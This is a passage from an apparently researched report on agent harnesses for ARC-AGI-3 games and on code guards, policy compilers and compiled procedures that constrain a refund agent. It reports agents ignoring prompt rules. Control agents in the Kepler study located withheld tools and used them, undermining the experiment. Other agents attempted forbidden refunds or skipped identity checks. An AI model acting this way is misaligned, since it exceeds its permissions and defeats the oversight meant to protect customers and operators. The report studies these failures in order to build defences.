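The model and its reasoning effort made the largest difference. The average score across the four versions rises from 34.4 in the top row to 72.5 in the bottom one, and every version improved with each step up in model or effort. Model and effort account for 92% of the variance in this table, the version of the agent for 5% and particular pairings for 3%, calculated as for the harness grids earlier. However, the four versions differ from each other much less than OpenHands and PI do, so the 5% is weak evidence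 about harnesses in general.

GPT-5.5 scored 7.7 points lower at high effort and 2.8 lower at xhigh when it had to maintain a program. Rodionov suggests that maintaining the program diverted effort from solving the game. But scores vary so much between games that chance could explain even the larger drop, which has a standard error of about 5.3 points, calculated from per-game scores. The safer conclusion is that the requirement brought GPT-5.5 no measurable benefit. GPT-5.4 scored about the same with and without the requirement at high effort, and four points higher with it at xhigh.

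Code can still help an agent that chooses when to write it. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (July 2026) describes games played by agents that could only keep notes and by agents that could also write their own tools. It picks out the games where the two differed most, so these examples don't show the average difference. In one, GPT-5.6 Terra cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions with notes alone, but all six in 256 actions with tools. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 finished all eight levels either way, using 271 actions with notes and 104 with tools. Most of the difference came on the last level, where the agent with only notes worked through a series of rotations in prose and used 133 actions.

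Faisal reports that Tufa Labs, a winner of an ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize, found that tools its developers had written in advance hurt its agent. The team credited its gains to better base models and to letting the model see the game as images.

The simplification prompts raised the score in three of the four settings. In the weakest setting, GPT-5.4 at high effort, the score fell by 2.9 points. Rodionov had expected this kind of trouble, because an agent that repeatedly rewrites a partly correct program can break the part that was right.

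The verification agent came first in all four settings, leading the textual agent by 2.3 to 13.1 points. The lead was smallest with GPT-5.5 at xhigh, where the two agents' scores on individual games differed widely in both directions. The verification agent scored higher on ten games, lower on ten and the same on five. On one game it scored 4.8 and the textual agent scored 90.6, which lowered its average by 3.4 points relative to the textual agent's. It had done well on that game in the other three settings, so it probably settled on a wrong idea in that run.

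GPT-5.5 gained more from extra reasoning than from verification, and used far fewer additional tokens. Raising the textual agent's reasoning effort from high to xhigh gained 13.7 points with 8% more tokens. Adding all of the verification agent's components at high effort gained 6.8 points with more than three times the tokens. A developer with a similar agent should probably raise the reasoning effort before asking for a simulator.

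### Checks the agent could skip

The verification agent's lead could have several causes because, unlike the simplification agent, it had a fixed interface, templates and checking programs as well as the instruction to reproduce every screen. The templates might help even if the agent never replayed anything. Rodionov also didn't test verification without the simplification prompts.

The agent's prompt included an instruction to run the checks after every change to its program, but the controller neither ran them nor looked at the results. The workspace also contained the plan executor, which stops a plan when a prediction fails, but no prompt mentioned it. In the terms used here, the whole verification package was guidance. The experiment tests a representation and its tools, and it can't show what would happen if the agent had to pass the replay before it could move.

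The agents didn't follow all their instructions. Rodionov notes that Codex sometimes went straight on to the next level instead of handing back control, and occasionally reset a level although the prompt forbade it. The subtitle of *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026), "A Language Model States the Rules but Skips the Test", describes a similar problem on these games.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) builds the check on the world model into the agent's actions. The agent acts by calling a function with a list of up to 100 moves and, if it has one, its own world model. As the agent plays the moves, the function compares the model's predictions with the real screens. The check is automatic when the agent supplies a model, but the agent can still leave the model out. The score on hidden games rose from 5.14 to 5.65 with this change. The same change also let the agent model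 a level, search it and play the moves in one step rather than several, so the check may have had little to do with the gain.

Measuring what such tools contribute is hard when the agents can find them. *Kepler* (2026), another world-model harness for these games, tried to run a control group without its tools but left them elsewhere on the same disk. All six control agents found them. Three copied the tools, and the others wrote scripts that called the originals. *Kepler* withdrew its published claim that the harness had roughly no net advantage and says that the harness's contribution is still unmeasured. Rodionov's textual agent had no checking programs to find, but it could write its own, which may be one reason the gap between the versions is small.

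### The same comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol

Rodionov then ran the textual and verification agents with a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both also got a newer version of Codex, a faster game client and a new prompt for when they were stuck. After a lost attempt, an agent that had spent more than 50 further actions on the level was asked what it had overlooked and told to try a different plan. Because of these changes, the scores are not closely comparable with those in the earlier table, but the two agents can be compared with each other.

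| Agent and effort | RHAE | Levels unsolved (of 183) | Actions | Weighted tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual, xhigh | 92.34 | 5 | – | 32.3 |
| Verification, xhigh | 98.97 | 0 | 8,347 | 90.8 |
| Textual, max | 95.97 | 0 | 10,111 | 30.6 |
| Verification, max | 98.77 | 0 | 7,758 | 103.5 |

At maximum effort, the textual agent finished every level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline of 17,135. One game, which it finished slowly, accounts for about two of the 2.8 points between the two agents. This model therefore did not need to maintain a simulator to finish these games, though maintaining one saved actions and let the agent finish them all at a lower effort setting.

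The verification agent outperformed the textual agent in all six comparisons. If the two were equally good, that would happen about once in 64 tries with independent comparisons, and somewhat more often here because the comparisons share the same games. This consistency is better evidence of a real advantage than the margin in any single comparison. However, the verification agent uses about three times as many tokens with Sol, which a shop might accept before issuing an irreversible refund but not before looking up an order.

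The workspace may explain much of the textual agent's success. Sol had scored only 38.3% on the same public games with OpenAI's improved harness. Prompts and other details also differed, but the size of the gap suggests that persistent files and the ability to run scripts matter more for this model's performance than whether it maintains a simulator.

The main weakness of these results is that the games are public. GPT-5.5 and Sol both came out after the games did and may have been trained on them. Rodionov removed the names of the benchmark and the games and cut off general internet access, but a model could still recognize a game from its screen. That would probably make the simulator look less useful than it is, because a model that already knows the rules doesn't need help discovering them. A textual agent that finishes every public game might therefore still fall well behind on new ones.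 Each agent also played each game only once, so a difference of a few points isn't enough to show which agent is better.

### Other agents that reach the top scores

Agents with explicit world models have scored close to 100% on the public games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one harness, Schema, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. In Schema, the model writes a program of each game's rules, tests it and plans with it, much as Rodionov's first agent did. Schema scored 98.98% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

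Part of that score comes from running some games twice. Opus 4.8 played every game, Fable 5 replayed those where it scored below 80, and Zeng and colleagues kept the higher score for each game. They did the same with Sol, using xhigh effort first and maximum effort for the repeats. This raises the average even if second attempts are no better on average than first ones. If an agent were equally likely to score 60 or 100 on a game, its average would be 80 in single runs and 90 under this rule. Rodionov's textual agent scored slightly higher with Sol, 95.97%, without a second try.

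Other agents have scored high both with and without a world model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho at 100% for $2,986 and Retrodict at 99.9% for $654. Tycho can have a separate builder write and test an executable world model, while Retrodict requires a proposed rule to reproduce the recorded history before the agent acts on it in the game. NVIDIA (2026) also reached 100%, using Claude Opus 5 in its AVO agent system. NVIDIA says it chose direct interaction with the games over building a programmatic world model. When agents of both kinds finish almost everything, we can no longer tell from the scores which design is better.

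They still differ in cost. Strands Agents, an agent toolkit whose developers built on the PRO-LONG harness, scored 99.95% with Opus 5. According to Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3*, PRO-LONG keeps the history in an external log and retrieves only the relevant parts. It used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than Schema and another specialized harness with similar scores. The agent relied heavily on code, writing 734 scripts over the 25 games, but it decided for itself what each game needed.

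*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents Native Python Object-Oriented Agents* (Furgale, Klingler and colleagues, 2026) reduces a multi-agent world-model system to one agent with a single page of instructions, and reports a better trade-off between score and cost than earlier systems. Its framework represents an agent as a Python object. The object's fields hold the agent's state, and its methods are the actions the model can take. A method with an ordinary body runs as normal code, while a method whose body is just three dots runs as a language-model loop.

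Furgale and colleagues' own example is a support agent. A method called `is_refund_eligible` checks in ordinary code that an order has arrived and that no more than 30 days have passed. Another method, `triage`, calls the model to read the customer's message and produce a ticket, and the software rejects any ticket whose priority is not between 1 and 5. The model can call the eligibility check, but nothing in the example requires it to. Furgale and colleagues want ordinary code to handle exact rules, arithmetic and changes of state, and the model to handle judgment. Such a design could include a world model of the refund system without making the agent rebuild it for each customer.

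The best evidence from unseen games comes from a much smaller system. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to the ARC Prize contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site. The entry scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard, which ranks entries on games that entrants can't see. It used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model, on a single graphics card, with nine hours to run and no internet access.

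The agent tries short batches of actions to test a theory about the rules. It then writes the rules it has confirmed, the ones it has ruled out and any reusable scripts to files, which survive when its context is replaced. Keeping the rejected theories is a sensible addition, since an agent that forgets why it gave up an idea may use up actions testing it again. This design is closer to Rodionov's textual agent than to a full simulator, and it shows that such notes can support good play on new games. But the system also relied on compressing the model to fit the hardware, faster decoding and, in one submission for each track, weights trained by reinforcement learning, and Frieder concludes that no single component explains the score.

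### Astra's own notation

GPT-6 Astra builds on its own much of what earlier agents had to be made to build by their harnesses. It chose which notes to carry forward as it played, and ARC Prize found that it invented a compact shorthand for them. The note `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` is a plan for moving two parts of a puzzle in order. Another, `rotate=(49,18)`, records where to click to rotate something, and `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west` gives the player's position and what it is carrying. These notes cover most of what a world model needs, including the state, the actions and some of the rules.

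In the PRO-LONG harness, where Astra could also run code, it wrote its own programs to play a maze game with guards. It started with one for finding its way, then added one for combat and one that modeled the guards' patrols. A fourth compared predictions with observations, much as the checks that Rodionov supplied did.

Claude Opus 5 did this before Astra. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections, which testers had not seen a model do before. It seems likely that capable models are starting to write down world models unprompted when it helps, as happened with chain-of-thought reasoning, so harnesses will need to require it less often.

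Training appears to have taught these models how to build a world model, but they still have to discover the rules of a particular game and keep them somewhere outside the weights during play. Some of that knowledge is in text that people can't see. Astra did far better in the harness that preserved its hidden reasoning. If its visible notes had contained everything it needed, preserving that reasoning should have helped much less.

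A model like Astra may not need a prescribed simulator to work out what a refund will do, which weakens one argument for making a shop's agent keep an explicit world model. But the shop's staff can't inspect hidden reasoning, and would struggle with notes such as `hub q2 (8↓)`. To check the agent's understanding of the refund system before it handles real money, they still have to ask for a readable description or a program they can test.

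## Checks that block a wrong action

A tested program of the refund system lets the shop's staff see whether the agent understands refunds, but it does not stop the agent from paying $640 without approval. A guard stops that payment by using ordinary code to check the model's proposed action against the shop's records and rules. The guard then either lets the action run or returns an error message to the model.

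### A guard for the refund

The check inside `issue_refund` looked at only one payment at a time, so the agent could refund the $640 camera in two halves. A more careful guard adds them up:

```
def check_refund(order_id, amount, session):
    order = shop_db.order(order_id)
    refunded = shop_db.refunds_started(order_id)
    total = refunded + amount
    if order.customer != session.verified_customer:
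        return "Blocked: verify the owner of this order first"
    if amount <= 0 or total > order.price:
        return "Blocked: this is not an amount left to refund"
    if total > 500 and not shop_db.manager_approved(order_id, total):
        return "Blocked: ask a manager to approve the total first"
    return "Allowed"
```

The model supplies only the order number and the amount. Everything else comes from records the agent cannot edit. The order database holds the price, the owner and any earlier refunds, the login system identifies the customer, and only managers can write approvals. If the guard accepted `approved=True` from the model, it would let through a mistake like the one Claude Opus 4.8 made about the junior analyst's account.

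The function `refunds_started` counts a refund as soon as the shop sends it, before the bank confirms it. If the connection times out during the $640 refund, the check therefore blocks a second attempt because nothing is left to refund. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that works this way. It records each permitted call before the tool runs, and if the result never arrives, it keeps the record and does not retry. The guard also ties each customer confirmation to one exact action and lets the agent use it only once, so a "yes" to one change cannot authorize a different one.

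### Guards that a model writes for itself

Writing a guard by hand is practical for one refund tool, but less so for hundreds of different environments. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had a language model write the guards for games instead. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly small model, to write programs that catch illegal moves. Such moves accounted for 78% of the model's losses in a chess competition on Kaggle.

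For each game, the model writes two Python functions, `is_legal_action`, which checks whether a move is legal on a given board, and `propose_action`, which suggests a move. Software runs this code in ten copies of the game for up to 1,000 steps, stopping a run at the first illegal move or crash. It then passes up to five failures back to the model, which rewrites the code. The model revises both functions if `is_legal_action` accepted an illegal move, but only `propose_action` if `is_legal_action` correctly rejected the move.

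A rewrite can make the code worse, so the software keeps the earlier versions in a tree. It scores each version by its share of legal moves and uses Thompson sampling, which favors promising versions but sometimes tries others, to choose which one to revise next. The process ends when every move is legal or time runs out. The process took 14.5 rounds on average, though chess took 64.

Lou and colleagues used code to block illegal moves in 145 text games, including chess, Sudoku and blackjack. They left out nine games played in free conversation, and where a game listed the available moves, they removed the list. In new test runs, the finished code prevented all illegal moves in every game.

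The guard was slightly less reliable when the language model chose the moves. In this setup, the model proposes a move, `is_legal_action` tests it, and a rejected move goes back to the model with a warning. Some illegal moves still got through in 7 of the 16 one-player games tested, and in the worst case 96.6% of moves were legal. This may be because the code was learned mostly from moves it generated itself, which included few of the odd moves that a language model suggests.

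Even so, the guard was enough for Gemini 2.5 Flash to outperform the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across 16 two-player games, Flash with the guard won 56.3% of its matches against Pro and lost 38.2%. In the one-player games, its average reward was 0.745 out of 1, compared with 0.707 for Pro and 0.673 for Flash without the guard.

Lou and colleagues also had the language model write a program that chooses every move, so that the model itself was not used during play. They scored each version of the program by its reward as well as its legality. On the one-player games, these programs averaged 0.870, slightly above the 0.844 of GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. They cost almost nothing to run, while the runs with GPT-5.2 at its two settings cost about $640. The programs scored higher than GPT-5.2 at high effort on only three games and lower on five, but their margins on those three were large. They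 did well on sliding and jumping puzzles, where a fixed method can be effective. Lou and colleagues did not try this for two-player games, which usually require a program to search through the opponent's possible replies.

A legal move can still be a bad one. In the fifteen puzzle, where the player slides numbered tiles into order, the guard raised Flash's share of legal moves from 84.7% to 96.6%, but Flash's reward rose only from 0.107 to 0.162. In another game, where the player decides when to stop waiting for a better offer, every agent made only legal moves, yet their rewards ranged from 0.55 to 0.80. Similarly, the refund guard would let the agent pay a customer $30 when the right amount was $45.

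### From a written policy to rules in code

When a game rejects an illegal move, the model can use the error to work out what to fix. A shop's payment system may accept a refund that breaks the shop's policy without returning an error, so a check that blocks such refunds must take its rules from the policy itself.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that translates written policies into guards. It first splits the policy into clauses. A language model then turns each clause into rules of the form "block this tool when this condition holds," choosing conditions from a list that people wrote for the domain. A program checks whether each rule can work at all. For example, the model turned "authenticate the user first" into a rule that also blocked the two lookup tools used for authentication, and the compiler removed those tools from the rule. The model does the translation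 five times, and the compiler keeps the rules that appear in a majority of the versions.

The compiler distinguishes preconditions from prohibitions because they behave differently when a fact is missing. If there is no record of a manager's decision, the precondition "Block the refund unless a manager has approved it" stops the payment, while the prohibition "Block the refund if a manager has rejected it" lets it through. The compiler therefore prefers preconditions for approval rules. The guard takes its facts from tool results and the customer's own messages, never from the agent's claims.

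Yu and colleagues tested the guard on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, with the open-weight model gemma-4-26B as the agent. They counted violations with a separate set of handwritten rules, so the count did not depend on the guard's own judgments.

| Measure | Airline, no guard | Airline, guard | Retail, no guard | Retail, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted changes that broke a rule* | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
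| pass@1 | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| pass^4 | 21.2% | 34.4% | 24.6% | 22.8% |
| Runs that succeeded without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

*With the guard, this counts only the changes that it allowed.

The guard clearly reduced violations, but the size of the reduction depends on how one reads the policy. The handwritten rules require a new confirmation for every change. If one "yes" may cover several announced changes, the violation rates without the guard fall to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for retail, and the retail advantage in the last row almost disappears.

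The improvement in airline pass^4 is statistically significant, while the small retail losses could be chance. The airline tasks may favor a guard because the right response is often to leave a booking alone. In a second test, with Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, the guard raised airline success from 22.8% to 46.8% (117 of 250 runs). It let through only 28 changes across all the runs, so at least 89 of the successful runs changed nothing. A guard is very effective when no change is the right outcome, but it helps less when a change is due, such as a refund owed to a customer.

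A second language model could also check each action against the policy. Yu and colleagues built such a checker and found no significant difference in task success between it and the coded guard. But the checker needed 347 model calls over 250 runs and made the average run 74% longer, while the guard made each decision in microseconds. With a small local model as the checker, pass^5 was 16 percentage points lower than with the guard. There seems to be little reason to use a second model to check a rule that code can express.

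In *MANTRA*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) find errors in the rules by translating a manual twice. A language model turns the manual into checks on the order of tool calls, and separately into a world model of the procedure. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, then looks for action sequences that one version allows and the other forbids. The researchers built this to grade agents after a run, but the same comparison could help a shop test its guard before using it.

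### Rules about what came first

"Verify the customer's identity before any refund" is a rule about history as well as the current state. The guard needs a record of what has happened, which *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* calls a trace. In logical notation, the rule is:

∀t: refund(order) at t ⇒ ∃t′ < t: verify(customer) at t′, and customer owns order

Every refund must follow a step that verified the owner of that order. The rule specifies the order's owner because an agent could otherwise verify one customer and refund another.

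Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of an agent's actions. Developers write the rules in a small language with words such as `Before` and `After`. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record of the run and uses a solver to check whether the run could still satisfy every rule. If it could not, Agent-C discards the call before it runs and has the model generate another. With an open-weight model, it can back up to an earlier point in the call, but with a commercial model it has to query the model again.

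In one retail task, a customer asked to return a digital camera. An agent supervised by DynaGuard, a language model that checks actions against a written policy, looked up the order and disclosed its details without first verifying the customer's identity. Agent-C would not have run the lookup. In another task, a customer demanded a PayPal refund for an order paid by credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue the refund even though its prompt contained the rule against doing so. Agent-C compares the requested payment method with the order record and rejects the call.

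The table gives results on ordinary τ-bench tasks. "Compliant" is the share of runs that followed the policy, and "useful" is the share that followed it and completed the task.

| Agent and task set | Compliant, no guard | Compliant, Agent-C | Useful, no guard | Useful, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
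| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

The 100% figures show only that the software enforced its rules as designed, and those rules may not have captured everything the shop wanted. The gains in useful runs are more informative and are largest for the weakest model. Part of each gain may come from the scoring, which counts a run as a failure if it completes the task but breaks the policy.

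Agent-C also has a weak point in how it handles confirmation. Its `action_confirmed` tool records that the customer has agreed to an action, but the agent calls this tool itself, so an agent that wrongly believes it has asked can satisfy the rule. LEANGUARD instead requires a confirmation from a screen outside the agent's control. In LEANGUARD's experiments, however, a language model simulated that screen and sometimes produced incorrect confirmations. A shop could avoid this problem with a real button that the customer presses.

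LEANGUARD's rules can require that an event happened at the previous relevant step, that it happened at least once, or that a condition has held since some event. A call runs only if a rule permits it, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies and no check fails for lack of data. Sankar and colleagues wrote the rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that the guard allows a call only when the rules do. The proof assumes that the database reports are accurate and that every important call passes through the guard. It does not cover mistakes in the rules or an agent telling a customer about a refund the shop never agreed to.

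Several other groups have built rule languages for agents. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes AgentSpec, which lets developers write constraints that software enforces during a run, and VIGIL, which checks the order of calls and how values pass between them. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) expresses nearly the same rule as the shop's, that an irreversible action on any object requires prior approval for that object. It tests such rules on recorded runs and concludes that they depend on reliable records of where information came from, so a log that shows an approval but not who gave it would be of little use to the shop.

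### What the agent does after a refusal

When a guard blocks a refund, the agent still has to help the customer. Sankar and colleagues compared two kinds of refusal message on τ²-bench, using five Qwen models. One stated only that the call had not run. The other also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer for confirmation.

Agents often repeated the same call after a bare refusal. The 2-billion-parameter model made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions when refusals gave no explanation, compared with 144 blocked calls for 104 actions when they did. Across all five models, agents later met the missing requirement and completed 5.5% of the blocked actions without explanations and 9.1% with them. The share remained small partly because many of the blocked actions should never have happened.

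Overall task success was 72.7% without a guard, 68.9% with refusals without explanations, and 70.9% with refusals that included explanations. Only the drop to 68.9% is statistically significant. Agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, in 28 of 1,390 runs, without the guard and none with it.

A guard that blocks a call can sometimes suggest a corrected one. Sankar and colleagues re-examined 252 refusals caused by a wrong value in the call, using a program to search for small changes to the call that the rules would allow. The program found one for 88 of the refusals, usually in about two milliseconds. Most of these changes redirected a refund to the original payment method. The effect of such suggestions on task success is unknown because the agents never received them during the runs.

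OpenAI's coding team uses the same idea when an agent breaks one of the team's software design rules. Lopopolo describes how the team divides each part of the product into fixed layers (Types, Config, Repo, Service, Runtime and UI). Code may depend on other layers only in one direction. Shared services such as login and usage tracking must enter through a single interface called Providers. Custom linters, which inspect code without running it, and structural tests detect violations.

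The linters also check naming, file size and the format of log entries. Codex wrote the linters, and the team made their error messages explain how to fix the problem. For example, if an agent uses the wrong logging function, the message can give the right one and show how to call it. The agent then gets the instruction when it needs it, instead of relying on a long document it read earlier.

The team starts many rules as documentation. When a reviewer notices a recurring fault, or a user reports a bug, the team either updates the documents or builds a check. If agents keep breaking a documented rule, the team enforces it in code. This seems a sensible way to choose which rules to enforce, because the team doesn't have to predict every mistake. The team also lets agents choose the method where it doesn't matter. For example, one rule requires the code to validate incoming data but doesn't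 specify a library.

Lopopolo gives no measurements of how much the linters helped. The team keeps few checks that block a change from merging into the main code, because it can correct mistakes afterward with little effort. That policy suits an internal software product better than a system that issues refunds, which are hard to reverse.

### Why a guard cannot make a required step happen

These guards all prevent wrong actions, but the customer with the broken camera also needs the agent to do something. Computer scientists have long treated these as two different kinds of requirement. A safety property requires that nothing bad happens. If a run violates it, the violation occurs at a definite point, and no later action can undo it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Whatever has happened so far in a run, some continuation could still satisfy it.

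"Never pay more than $500 before a manager approves" is a safety property. The agent breaks it as soon as it pays more than $500 without approval, and a later approval doesn't change that. "Every approved refund is eventually paid" is a liveness property. A refund that is still unpaid doesn't break it, because the agent might still pay it.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it works by watching a program run and halting it before a violation. Basin (2012) summarizes the result as two conditions. The monitor must be able to tell from the sequence of actions whether the policy holds, and a run that satisfies the policy must also have satisfied it at every earlier point.

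Suppose a manager has approved the $640 refund and the agent has not yet paid it. The monitor can halt the agent or let it continue, but it can't make the agent pay. The customer doesn't get the money if the agent is halted, and an agent that continues may look up the order again, write a friendly message or do nothing useful for another hundred steps.

Adding a deadline doesn't solve this, because even some safety properties need more than a monitor that can only halt the agent. "Pay every approved refund within three days" is technically a safety property, because there is a definite moment when the shop has broken it. But halting the agent on the third day doesn't pay the customer or stop the deadline from passing.

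The guards for language models are somewhat more flexible than Schneider's monitor, since they can refuse one action and let the agent try another. They can also block the agent from finishing. For example, the shop could forbid the agent to close a case while an approved refund remains unpaid. This would catch an agent that forgot the payment, and an error message could remind it to pay the refund. But the agent could still run out of time or money without paying.

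Agent-C has the same limit. Its `After` rule can require one call to follow another, such as closing a file after opening it. If the model tries to end the run without the required call, the software marks the run as an error, but it doesn't make the call.

This limit affects much of ordinary office work. Most of the criteria in HANDBOOK.md check that the agent did something the handbook required. The rest check for forbidden actions, many of which a guard could prevent, including the unauthorized dismissal. To guarantee the required steps, software has to carry them out itself or control the order of the agent's work.

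## Procedures turned into programs

A skipped check is harder to notice than a failed one. Suppose the shop's written procedure requires the agent to compare the camera's serial number with the one on the order before it pays a refund. If the agent compares them and they differ, the mismatch appears in the log and someone can look into it. If the agent never compares them, the log contains no error and the refund looks like any other. The newsletter llmsresearch makes the same point about agents that skip a verification step.

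A guard could block the payment until the shop's records show that the serial numbers match, but it can't make the agent tell the warehouse afterward to expect the broken camera. A compiled procedure, which is a program made from the written procedure, can handle both steps. It fixes the order of the steps and calls the model only where the work needs judgment. For the $640 refund, the program would look up the order, compare the serial numbers, request the manager's approval, make the payment and notify the warehouse. It would call the model to read the customer's message and write the reply. The program can't make the manager answer, and it can still crash, but it won't skip a step because the model overlooked it.

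### How SIGIL compiles a skill

The people who know a procedure best are often not programmers. *SIGIL* (Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) describes a compiler that translates the procedure into a program for them. It starts from a skill, Anthropic's name for a folder of instructions, scripts and other resources that an agent can load when a task needs them. The main file, SKILL.md, explains the procedure in ordinary prose.

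A language model first reads the skill and lists its requirements. For each one, it records the supporting passage and whether the action is mandatory, optional or forbidden. Ordinary code then checks that the passage appears in the skill. This catches requirements that cite a nonexistent passage, but not those where the model misunderstood a real one.

SIGIL then sorts the operations in the procedure into three kinds:

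- An executable operation is one that code or an available tool can carry out, such as looking up a contract.
- A semantic operation needs interpretation, such as deciding whether a complaint describes damage. The program calls the model for it and supplies only the information that this step needs.
- A delegated operation is a piece of work that the skill deliberately leaves open, so an agent chooses its own steps.

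The sorting depends on the available tools as well as the wording of the skill. For example, looking up a contract is executable only if software can query a contract register.

The compiler then arranges the operations in a graph that shows which step may follow which, including branches and loops. Each value passed between steps has a declared type. For example, a contract's status might have to be "valid", "expired" or "missing". Software can therefore detect a step that reads a value no earlier step has produced.

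Before generating code, SIGIL checks that every requirement has a counterpart in the graph, that mandatory steps haven't become optional, and that references to tools work. It uses code to repair mechanical faults, such as a broken reference. If the fault lies in the interpretation, a model revises the affected part. After a fixed number of unsuccessful repairs, compilation fails and produces no program.

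Fixed rules then translate the finished graph into Jac, a programming language. No model takes part in this last stage, so the skill is not interpreted a second time.

### A procedure for health data

One of the skills in the SIGIL study concerns HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records. It forbids sending protected health information to an outside vendor without a valid business associate agreement, a contract in which the vendor accepts duties to protect the data. In Python, the central part of a compiled program might look like this:

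```
def share_note(note, vendor):
    protected = ask_model("Does this contain protected health data?",
                          note, answers=["yes", "no"])
    if protected == "yes":
        agreement = registry.status(vendor)
        if agreement != "valid":
            return escalate(note, vendor)
    return send(note, vendor)
```

The model judges whether the note contains protected information, because the skill provides guidance for that decision but no software to make it. The program handles the remaining steps. If the model answers "yes", the program can reach `send` only when the agreement is valid, so the model cannot skip the lookup or accept an expired agreement. The compiler can handle prohibitions similarly. The skill prohibits putting protected information in logs, so the graph must contain no path that passes a value marked as protected to a logging step.

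The weak point is the model's answer. Suppose the program asks the model whether a note identifies a patient, and the model answers "no" because the note contains a record number but no name. The program then follows the procedure correctly and sends the note to a vendor that has no agreement. A stricter program would check for an agreement before sending any note. The wrong answer would then do no harm at this step, but the program would also hold back some notes that the vendor could safely receive.

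### How well the programs followed the written skill

Dantanarayana and colleagues tested SIGIL on 11 public skills, including ones for privacy law, security audits, clinical reports and the validation of laboratory methods. They wrote three tasks for each skill and ran each of the 33 tasks three times per configuration. Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6-Sol each compiled every skill once. Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.2, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B then ran the tasks.

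The main measure is adherence, the share of applicable requirements that a run satisfies. An agent that does the right things in the wrong order fails every requirement that depends on that order. With the original written skill, adherence ranged from 26.2% to 54.0% depending on the model. With the programs Claude Opus 5 compiled, it was 100%. Earlier versions of the paper give lower figures for SIGIL, such as 88.6%, but they used different sets of skills, so the figures aren't comparable.

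The perfect score is somewhat suspect. GPT-5 judged whether each run had met each requirement, and for compiled programs it saw the program's structure as well as the record of the run. The structure earned no automatic credit, but a judge that sees a branch for checking the agreement may be more likely to mark everything around it as correct. A wrong semantic decision also fails the requirement, so the perfect score means that GPT-5 found no such mistakes in any of these runs, which is surprising for a model as small as Llama-3.1-8B.

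By Dantanarayana and colleagues' count, 83.7% of the requirements became part of the programs' structure. That includes steps where the program forces a model call but can't ensure a correct answer. So even a perfect score depends partly on models judging correctly and following written instructions. The gap between 54% and 100% is likely too large to be due entirely to a lenient judge, but the 100% figure is probably too high.

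The reference list of requirements is more trustworthy. GPT-5 drafted it separately from the compiler and experts corrected it against the source text, so it could contain requirements that SIGIL missed. But each compiler model translated each skill only once, so the results don't show how often a second attempt would introduce a mistake that the first avoided.

### Better instructions as an alternative

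A shop might prefer to improve its written instructions and leave the agent in charge. *GEPA* (2025) describes a system that does this automatically. It runs an agent, has a language model explain in words what went wrong, tries revised instructions and combines lessons from its best attempts. SkVM takes another approach and adapts a skill to the model and harness that will use it. Dantanarayana and colleagues compared both with SIGIL, using GPT-4o to run the tasks:

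| Method | Adherence |
|---|---|
| Original skill | 32.6% |
| Skill adapted by SkVM | 31.7% |
| Skill optimized by GEPA | 37.2% |
| Program compiled by SIGIL | 100% |

GEPA had one advantage, which was that its 45 trials optimized adherence directly with feedback on individual requirements, but it still gained less than five points. This supports the view that clearer wording doesn't solve the problem when a model has to remember and order many steps. However, GPT-4o is an old model, and the comparison doesn't include a current one, which might make much better use of improved instructions.

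Written skills help agents finish tasks. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 87 tasks from fields such as natural science, finance and office work, with programs that check the results. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, skills that people had prepared raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. When agents had to write their own skills first, three combinations did 8.1 to 11.5 points worse than with no skill. A compiler therefore needs a good procedure to start from, and for now people seem to write better ones than agents do.

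On SkillsBench, SIGIL's programs scored 3.5 to 35.7 points higher than the original skills, depending on the model. These gains are more convincing than the adherence scores because they were graded by ordinary tests. SIGIL's evaluation gave partial credit for each test passed, while Li, Liu and colleagues count a task only if it passes every test, so the scores are not comparable.

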